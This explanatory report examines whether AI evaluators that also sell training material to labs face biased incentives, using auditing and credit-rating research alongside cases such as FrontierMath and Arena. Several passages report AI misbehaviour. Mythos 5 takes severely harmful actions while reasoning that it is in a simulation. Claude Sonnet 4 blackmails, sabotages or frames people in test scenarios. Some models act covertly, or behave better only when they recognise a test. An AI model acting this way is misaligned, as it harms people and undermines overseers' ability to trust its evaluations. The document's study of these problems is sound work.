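Nevo told Globes that Irregular hadn't lost any clients, that its relationships with them had become stronger, and that they wanted it to lead joint research on what to do next. He had given the interview before Google's disclosure, when the public knew of only three affected labs. The next day, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company, which had 50 employees, was raising money in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital that wasn't yet final.

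The labs may have been sensible to keep Irregular as a supplier and supervise it more closely. They shared responsibility, and Anthropic said it was treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular now knows more than most about how such tests fail, and security engineers often argue that punishing people who report mistakes teaches them to hide the next one. Alongside the measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

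The labs may also have kept using Irregular because they had little choice or valued discretion. Few companies can build realistic ranges for frontier models, and changing suppliers would break the continuity of test results. Irregular exposed several outside organisations to attack, declined to say how many customers were involved and then got more work, so the market hasn't disciplined it much. The labs' satisfaction is also a poor guide to the public interest, because the people whose systems were attacked weren't Irregular's customers.

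Nevo is the only source for the claim that relations grew stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that they looked forward to working with Irregular further, which confirms that they stayed but doesn't explain their reasons.

### Environments that teach a model when to stop

Irregular said in August that the incident it examined revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, because most frontier models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but no longer held that view by September.

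Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Mythos 5, for example, decided it was in a simulation partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic replayed the run from various points and made it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these tests, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

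Training environments may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic takes an environment it built to improve a skill, makes the task impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. At the time, Anthropic was unsure of the environments' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Staff found the version trained without them much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

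In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of these environments. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The mean score was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version trained with the wider set. This is decent evidence that such material can improve conduct, because both versions started from the same checkpoint and Anthropic tested them on scenarios kept out of training. But the experiment compares only two training runs, a model did the scoring, and Anthropic never found the root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

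The same investigation also points to a risk that a model trained mostly in imitation websites and networks will learn to assume that everything is an imitation. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the correct grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of its episodes, occurred mostly in flawed tasks with no proper solution, and became rarer as training went on. Anthropic therefore doubts that training rewarded the habit. Still, a realistic range that teaches a model to attack whatever it can reach could encourage the kind of behaviour that caused trouble in Irregular's tests.

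A range vendor could build environments that teach the opposite. It already has networks and targets, and would only need to make the flag unreachable, leave open a tempting route that is out of bounds, and reward the model for stopping. That would fit Nevo's description of training models "to make them safer". But Anthropic doesn't credit an outside supplier with the environments in its experiment, and Irregular hasn't said it makes environments of this kind.

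## Whether training sales bias the seller's evaluations

An evaluator can mislead readers without falsifying any scores. Suppose a company tests a lab's model for hacking ability and also sells the lab practice networks. If it fears losing the customer over a harsh report, it can choose scenarios in which the model is likely to look good, skip a slow and expensive attack that might have worked, describe a worrying result mildly, or leave a bad result out of the public version of the report. The choice of scenarios is probably the hardest to catch, because every number in the report is still true.

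Self-review can bias an evaluator even when it has no fear of losing a client. In accounting, the term refers to an auditor having to check work that its own firm did (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023, *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*). An AI evaluation company faces the same problem if it sells a lab attacks for adversarial training and then tests the trained model, because the score also reflects how well its own product worked.

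Selling training material could bias a company's evaluations against the lab as well as in its favour. The company gains when its tests uncover weaknesses that the material could fix, so a low score before the purchase and a higher one afterwards would help its sales most. An evaluator could also be frank with the lab's engineers but mild in public, because a harsh private finding can bring in a training order while a harsh public one can embarrass the customer.

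### What candour costs

A simple formula shows how training income adds to the fear of losing a customer. Let e be a company's yearly income from testing a lab's models, t its yearly income from selling that lab training material, and q the probability that a harsh report ends the relationship. The expected cost of candour is

q(e + t)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns $1 million from testing a lab's models and that a candid evaluation has a 10% chance of losing it the lab's business. If the company sells the lab no training material, the expected cost of candour is $0.1 million. If it also sells the lab $10 million of training material, the expected cost is 10% of $11 million, or $1.1 million. The tenfold ratio of training sales to testing income is a guess, because the startup employee's estimate that Epoch AI published compared requests, not income.

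Softening a report has an expected cost of sL, where s is the probability that someone exposes it and L is the loss that would follow. With a 5% chance of exposure and a loss of $10 million, that cost is $0.5 million. A company that cared only about money and sold only tests would report honestly, because honesty would cost it $0.1 million. With the training contract, it would soften the report. Honesty and softening cost the same when training income reaches $4 million.

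Evaluation companies employ people who care about honesty, and many evaluators went into this work because they worry about AI. The formula measures the pressure on them, not how they respond to it. Its assumptions could also overstate or understate that pressure. A lab that badly needs a seller's environments might keep buying them even after an unfavourable report. In the example, q would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% to bring the cost of candour back down to $0.1 million. On the other hand, a displeased lab could cut its training order by 10% without ending the relationship, which would cost the seller as much as losing the whole testing contract, and no outsider would notice.

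Quick and colleagues review accounting theory that suggests two refinements. Linda DeAngelo's model starts from the observation that auditors often do a new client's first audit at a loss and earn the money back in later years. A client who threatens to leave therefore puts those later profits at risk. By the same logic, t should include the training sales that an evaluator hopes to make, so a company that has sold a lab only tests may already feel the pressure.

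In Rick Antle's model, consulting fees are a possible way for managers to legally reward a lenient auditor. OpenAI has promised that payment never depends on the results. A lab could keep such a promise and still place a bigger training order with a tester whose report it liked. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this.

### Judging a model that one helped to train

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique of data companies that rank AI models, notes that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own leaderboard. The paper also simulates what can go wrong when such a company acts in good faith. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one imaginary company, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of another, Beta. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's, had the two trained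 models answer 805 new questions, and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the results.

Alpha's judge preferred Alpha's model in 50.7% of comparisons, while Beta's judge preferred it in 39.1%. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by 44 points on the Elo scale, which popular leaderboards use. Developers have publicly boasted about leads of only 5 to 20 points.

The researchers calculate a somewhat stronger bias for GPT-4o than for Claude, 12.9% against 10.5%, but only because they divide the same gap of 93 comparisons between the two judges by different numbers. The simulation also can't show which judge was biased. Beta's model may really have been better, in which case Alpha's judge was the biased one.

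Still, no payments were involved, and neither company had put test questions into its training data. The judges seem to have simply favored answers in their own style. People might do this either less or more than AI models do.

A tester's taste has little effect when a program decides the result, as in a capture-the-flag task. It matters more when someone has to judge whether a refusal was firm enough or how dangerous a partial answer was, as safety evaluations often require. A tester who has spent months teaching a model what a good refusal looks like will probably recognise one when the model produces it, but may overlook a failure that the training never covered.

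### Auditors who also sold consulting

Accountants have had a similar conflict for decades. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after it emerged that its accounts had concealed large debts. Andersen, which had approved those accounts, stopped auditing public companies the following year.

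At the invented 10% chance of losing Enron as a client, consulting would have raised Andersen's expected loss from candid auditing from $2.5 million to $5.2 million. But the $25 million in audit fees already gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, so the case can't show that consulting changed how it audited.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, examined two warning signs of earnings management across many American companies: profits that just reached or narrowly beat expectations, and large discretionary accruals, meaning that much of the reported profit depended on managers' accounting choices and not on cash. Both signs were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, and less common at companies that paid more for the audit itself. Share prices also dipped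 slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees. The correlation between fees and warning signs does not establish that auditors condone such accounting for clients who pay them well, although MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* presented the study as showing this.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Companies dread these warnings because lenders may become less willing to lend. They found no significant link between the warnings and either non-audit fees or total fees, and concluded that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by giving in to clients.

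The formula offers one way to reconcile the two studies. If a company goes bankrupt months after a clean report, the auditor's mistake is likely to be exposed. Generous accounting choices are harder to spot. An auditor might therefore insist on issuing a warning but accept generous accruals. Later research on accruals doesn't clearly support this explanation. Quick and colleagues list one 2003 study that found no link between accruals and non-audit fees, and another that found a link for only one of several measures.

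Their review of 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022 finds no clear overall evidence that non-audit fees reduce the actual quality of audits. Of the 19 studies of going-concern opinions that they tabulate, ten found no effect, four found harm, and five had mixed results. Several studies linked tax advice to better audits. However, the review finds that investors tend to trust an audit less when the auditor earns high fees for other work. An AI evaluator that sells training material could face the same distrust even if its tests were flawless.

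The lack of clear harm is only limited reassurance, because researchers can't observe audit quality directly. Quick and colleagues criticise nearly every proxy used in its place. Going-concern samples are often small, and accruals are a noisy measure. A company may also fix its problems with the consultant's help and then receive a clean report that is correct. AI testing has a similar difficulty, because a model that scores well after training on the tester's attacks may really be safer.

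Timing also seems to matter. Several of the American studies in the review found harm before Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002 and none afterwards. One of them, by Causholli and colleagues, found this pattern for consulting work that auditors sold to the client later, which fits the idea that the hope of future sales can influence a report. AI evaluators in 2026 are more like auditors before the 2002 rules than after.

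Selling other services may also harm evaluations by distracting the seller. Erik Beardsley and colleagues found that audit quality suffered in offices that put more emphasis on non-audit work, according to *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (2020), a University of Notre Dame announcement. The harm appeared in accounts that companies later had to correct, but not in accruals. An evaluation company whose best engineers are busy with a large training order could run worse tests for the same reason. The resulting errors could favor the lab or count against it.

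### Credit ratings and pollution readings

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test, because two agencies often rate the same borrower and defaults can be observed later. *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Becker and Baghai, 2018) examines ratings issued in India between 2010 and 2015, when agencies had to report what borrowers paid them for consulting and other services. Agencies that sold a borrower such services rated it on average 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than agencies that didn't. Ratings also rose with the amount the borrower paid for these services.

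Becker and Baghai compared borrowers with the same rating and found that consulting clients defaulted much more often than the others, and that the difference grew with the fees. If agencies had rated clients higher because advising them had given good reason to think they were safe, the two groups should have defaulted about equally often.

An average of 0.3 notches is small, but the effect was particularly large near important thresholds, such as the rating that separates ordinary bonds from risky ones. Some labs similarly promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, so a slight bias could matter a lot when a model is close to that level.

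*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The reported price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them. Under this system, 29% of audit reports falsely put the factory's pollution below the legal limit.

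The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors working under both systems at the same time, which suggests that incentives rather than character explained most of the false reports. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution.

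The experiment did not involve auditors selling a second product. The researchers also tested the changes only as a package, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. But the experiment does show that auditors who depend on the companies they inspect can give systematically wrong reports, and that different incentives can largely correct this.

### How AI testing differs from auditing

Auditors need a licence, which they can lose. The law requires public companies to be audited, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor has to find another. Auditors also work to agreed standards, which make it easier to prove that a report is bad.

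Most AI evaluators have none of this support. A lab can respond to a harsh report by not commissioning another one. No agreed standard sets how many attacks a red-teamer must try or what failure rate is too high, so a critic would struggle to prove that a report was too mild. In terms of the formula, these gaps make an evaluator more likely to lose its customer by being candid, and less likely to be exposed if it softens a report.

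The first laws are starting to change this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers, though no developer has to use one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

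Other differences count in the AI evaluators' favour. Managers who inflate their accounts already know the truth and want the auditor to miss it. A lab that pays someone to attack its model often doesn't know what will happen and has good reason to find out, because a missed weakness could harm the lab after release. Anyone with access to a released model can also repeat many of the tests, whereas outsiders can't redo an audit of a company's books. The studies of accountants, credit raters and pollution auditors therefore help explain how a bias might arise in AI testing, but we can't use them to estimate its size.

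### The dispute over evaluators' independence

Some critics doubt that outside evaluators are independent at all, whether or not they sell training material. A few people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want funders to stop supporting evaluations altogether. They point out that labs decide who gets access to a model, when, and on what terms, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has to avoid offending the lab. Many evaluators have also worked at the labs, or may want to later. These critics add that testing requires outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it's safe.

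Some evaluators' own staff share much of the complaint about access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of METR and other evaluators, warns that the need for continued access can put implicit pressure on testers to soften critical conclusions. It adds that paying testers the same fee whatever they find isn't enough, because they may still believe that future work depends on the result. Kalkar and colleagues say that labs largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving embedded evaluators employee-like privileges, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten those evaluators' independence.

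Even a nonprofit evaluator depends on access, which is a form of income. If the evaluator values access at *a*, its loss from candour becomes *q*(*e* + *t* + *a*). An evaluator that accepts no money can therefore still have a lot to lose, so refusing to sell training material would remove only part of the problem.

The other complaints bear less directly on bias. The objection about the burden of proof applies equally to honest and dishonest evaluators. Supporters of evaluations reply that laws requiring audits are of little use without people who can carry them out, and the Illinois law has strengthened this reply. Evaluators hire people who have worked with labs because few others understand frontier models, and financial regulators hire from banks for a similar reason. A tester's old job may justify extra scrutiny, but it is weak evidence that a particular finding is wrong.

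Companies that sell both testing and training material can also argue in their defence that they have too many customers to depend on any one, that their business relies on a reputation for honesty, and that working closely with labs teaches them things an outsider would never learn.

Having many customers helps keep a company's evaluations honest, though not always for the reason given. Suppose five labs each pay a company $1 million for testing and $10 million for training material, again with invented numbers. A harsh report on one lab still has an expected cost of $1.1 million, but the penalty for softening it has changed. If the softening were exposed and the other four labs all left, the company would lose $44 million. A 5% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $2.2 million, twice that of the harsh report.

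But a lab buys training environments to improve its models, and it may not much care that the seller went easy on a competitor. Damage to the company's reputation as a tester might therefore threaten only its testing income. If the other four labs cancelled only their testing contracts, the company would lose $4 million. The expected penalty would then be just $0.2 million, and softening would be profitable again.

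Sellers also have few frontier labs to sell to. Brundage and colleagues note that in other professions a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A company would need at least seven equally large customers to keep each below 15%. Gray Swan has more customers than that, but their shares of its revenue are private. Even having many customers may not protect a company's independence. Enron accounted for less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled its audit depended on it far more than the firm did. In a small evaluation company, the person who signs off a lab's report may also depend on that lab's orders for their job.

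The argument from reputation has some support in auditing research, since DeFond and colleagues thought that reputation and lawsuits kept auditors honest. Andersen's collapse shows that exposure can ruin a firm, but also that this risk doesn't always deter misconduct. An evaluation company needs the good opinion of the labs that pay for its tests, and they may value discretion as well as accuracy, while the public bears the risk if the results are wrong. Irregular says it kept all its customers after the 2026 incidents. Reputation also matters less to a company that expects to leave the testing business, as Patronus AI did when training environments became more profitable.

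Knowing a client more closely helps an evaluator. Quick and colleagues describe how consulting can teach auditors about a client's business and help them find errors. *Auditors' incentives and audit quality* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds that the chance to sell other services can improve auditors' incentives while somewhat reducing their independence. An AI evaluation company that watches models learn from its training environments probably gets better at guessing where they will fail.

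Credit rating agencies could have made the same defence, and default rates contradicted it, which is a reason not to accept it on trust here. A comparable check for AI would measure whether models from an evaluator's training customers cause more trouble after release than other models with the same test results. Nobody appears to have done this. An evaluator can also gain much of the same knowledge without selling anything, if the lab shares its records and lets its staff answer questions, as Anthropic did for METR.

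### Whether an evaluator is known to have done it

There appears to be no documented case of an AI evaluator changing or withholding a finding to protect its training sales. The closest case concerns Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development, and Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4.

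Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. An Epoch contractor complained publicly on their behalf. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have "negotiated harder" for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch later said that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract only partly explains why they weren't told.

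Epoch did not disclose who had paid for the benchmark or who could see the problems, but it did not withhold a test result. OpenAI had commissioned a benchmark, not training material, and none of this shows that o3's score was wrong. The case still shows how an evaluator can withhold information without anyone deciding to hide bad news. Epoch had agreed to OpenAI's terms in advance, and readers of the o3 result could not have known those terms. By the time Epoch explained them, OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems, so Epoch was writing about a continuing customer.

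Irregular also withheld information when it refused to say how many customers its error had affected, but that information was about its own mistake rather than a finding about a model.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that evaluators behave well. If an evaluator never runs a test that might embarrass a lab, there is no result to leak. If it softens a report before publication, only the people who saw the draft will know, and non-disclosure agreements may bind them. Suppose, for illustration, that each softened report had a 5% chance of coming to light. If evaluators had softened 20 reports, there would still be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none of them.

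## Whether training on a tester's material spoils the measurement

An honest evaluator can publish a misleading score if the lab has trained its model on material from the company that wrote the test. Suppose a lab's model solves 40% of a company's private accounting test and 40% of an unrelated accounting test that other people wrote. The lab then buys 2,000 training tasks from the company, none of them in the private test. After training on them, the model solves 70% of the company's test and 45% of the unrelated one.

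In this invented example, nobody has cheated, and the company reports the 70% correctly. If the unrelated test is a fair guide to accounting in general, only 5 of the 30 points the model gained reflect skill it can use elsewhere. A rival model that solves 55% of both tests would score 15 points lower on the company's test, even though it does better on unfamiliar work. The other 25 points may still be useful to customers whose work closely resembles the company's tasks, but the 70% doesn't measure accounting skill in general.

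The harm from an inflated score depends on what the test measures. If a hacking score is inflated, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and a lab might add safeguards too early. Companies that sell attack data risk a worse error, because training on that data can inflate a model's score for resisting attacks, which makes the model look safer than it is and might lead the lab to release it too soon.

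### Copies, near copies and house style

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test task in the training data. The model can memorise the answer, and its score then shows little about its ability. A lab can find such copies by searching its training data for the test's wording, but an outside evaluator usually can't because the data is private.

A near copy of a test task has the same structure but different names, figures or wording, so a search for matching text will miss it. Near copies are a particular risk in the trade in training environments because sellers and labs often make new tasks by changing parts of existing ones. If a test task and a training task come from the same template, a model that has learned the training task has already learned most of the test task.

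Tasks can also share a house style without sharing any content. A team of task writers might usually put the decisive rule in an email attachment, include one decoy record, and write graders that check only the final state of the database. A model that practises on hundreds of the team's tasks can learn to look in the attachment first. Searching the training data for copies of test tasks won't reveal this. It also isn't contamination in the strict sense, so a company can truthfully call its test uncontaminated while selling training tasks in the same style.

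Sometimes the training data contains an answer that the test's author doesn't know about. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no earlier model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author had never heard of the preprint. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a spectrum of such cases, which starts with repeating a published solution and moves towards combining known results in ways that can count as genuine research. It is often hard to say where a particular answer belongs on that spectrum.

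### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has measured what happens when a lab trains a model on material that closely resembles a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with a test in which a model acts as an agent in a fictional company. The model has a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, depending on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

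The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Although every example showed good behavior in much the same situation, the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

The researchers then improved the answers by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules to the model's prompt while it wrote them. The new answers explained why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it. The researchers removed the instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told. Training on the new answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of material lowered it to about 1%.

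Training on the test-like scenarios almost eliminated misconduct on the test, but it didn't reduce misconduct in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better behaved.

Material that looked nothing like the test worked better. In one dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. Although this dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest test-like set, it produced the same improvement on the test, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate of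 misconduct was 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories of AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't focus on blackmail. Adding software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

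No outside evaluator was involved, and Anthropic knew exactly how its training material resembled its test. A lab that buys tasks from its evaluator may not know this, so it could repeat the narrow version of the experiment by accident and mistake the result for a real improvement. The advice dataset suggests that an evaluator could sell material without ruining its own test if the exercises differ from the test in form, so that a better score means the lesson has carried over. Such exercises are a less attractive product for an evaluator that wants to advertise quick gains on its own leaderboard.

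### What OpenAI's access did to FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how hard it is to find out afterwards whether access to a test has affected scores. OpenAI funded the work, which Epoch disclosed late. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and could see all of them except a held-out set.

Epoch AI described the held-out set inconsistently. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu called the set "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch's full statement said that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions without their solutions. Epoch was still finalising the set when o3's score was already public. Withholding the solutions helps, but a lab that has the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, or have a model try each one many times and train on its most common answer.

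Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and there is no evidence that it broke this agreement. But the disputed o3 score came from OpenAI's own testing, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch took no part. Epoch thought its results might differ because OpenAI had used better software around the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

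Epoch has since compared scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on the rest. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the original set, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same comparison for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them out |
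|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the ones it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the visible problems in Tiers 1–3, but both models did much worse on them in Tier 4, which contamination can't explain. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

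The comparison would probably have missed a moderate advantage. Tiers 1–3 had only 53 problems with held-out solutions, so the two scores would have to differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier. A better check would be to test a model from a lab that has seen neither set of problems on both sets. If that model had the same gap, the cause would be difficulty. If only OpenAI's models did relatively better on the problems OpenAI could see, access would be the more likely cause.

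Errors in the test were a bigger problem than any documented contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 and removed 12. According to a Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during its testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag doubtful problems, and mathematicians checked each one. OpenAI's access therefore probably made the test more accurate. A wrong answer key can also help expose contamination, because a model that repeats the key's mistakes has probably seen the key.

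The original dispute now matters little for ranking models. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI has exclusive access, so Anthropic's model reached 90% without Anthropic seeing the problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, AI models had between them solved every problem in it, and Epoch declared it saturated.

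Epoch has also changed its practices. It promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and its benchmark pages now disclose OpenAI's funding. In October 2026 it began publishing reviews of AI benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI also sells access to some of its graders. According to its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, labs and others can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and the fees help to fund new problems. Epoch promises to offer access to everyone on the same terms and never exclusively. A lab could use such a grader for reinforcement learning, but there is no known solution for the model to memorise. If the grader is sound, a model that passes has solved a problem that mathematicians hadn't. Selling this kind of grader therefore damages the test less than selling one for problems with known answers,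 though the benchmark loses each problem that is solved.

### Arena's votes as training material

Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, compares the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about two million of these comparisons and argued that developers could train for the test, even though the constant arrival of new requests should make that hard.

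Many of the requests were repeats. The researchers looked at 197,217 requests that the AI company Cohere received through the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near duplicates within each month cut that month's total by about a fifth on average. Of the requests from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when requests with very similar meanings were included.

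Some developers received far more of this material than others. Developers that hosted their own models saw every request sent to those models, while others could ask for only 20% of the data involving theirs. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and the developers of 83 open-weight models a combined 29.7%.

To measure how much the data helped, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model. The training was identical except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. They gave each copy 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena had built from its users' requests. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

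| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena. The rise in win rate is convincing, at least for a small model that they had barely tuned. Their conclusion that the benefit was specific to Arena is less convincing, because MMLU doesn't measure how well a model writes a helpful answer. A model could become much better at conversation without learning more chemistry or law. A different test of open-ended conversation, with requests from people who don't use Arena, would have been a fairer comparison. The win rate also came from an AI judge instead of human voters, although ArenaHard results correlate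 closely with Arena's rankings.

Arena also let some developers test several versions of a model privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. If, for example, 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, which is as large as some of the leads developers have boasted about. New votes after release would correct for this luck, but not for the developer having picked the version that best suited Arena's voters.

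Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena disputed the paper's findings, saying that all developers were welcome to submit more models for testing and that one developer's choice to do so was not unfair to another. Open submission would make the competition fairer, but it wouldn't make the scores a better measure of general ability. If every lab trained on Arena data, the ranking might be fair and still mostly show which model best suited Arena's users.

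Arena launched a paid evaluation service for labs and other companies in September 2025. The service had brought it to $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). When it announced the funding, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it was taking on this role. It now also ranks models by how often they do things users didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely say they have finished a task.

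Arena sells developers detailed analyses of their models, based on visitors' feedback. These aren't training tasks, so the service doesn't clearly fit the definition of dual revenue. But a lab can use such an analysis to improve its ranking without training on the votes. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer who knows what Arena's users ask can change the mix of its other training data or generate similar requests. So although Arena sells the service as evaluation, it gives labs some of the benefit of training material.

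### Training that teaches a model to recognise the test

In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding their actions from users. Apollo also tests frontier models for this behaviour, so it helped train against what it measures. The trained models acted covertly less often in tests. However, models sometimes behave better because they recognise that they are being tested, which may explain part of the drop. The joint work would be an example of dual revenue only if OpenAI had paid Apollo for both the testing and the training.

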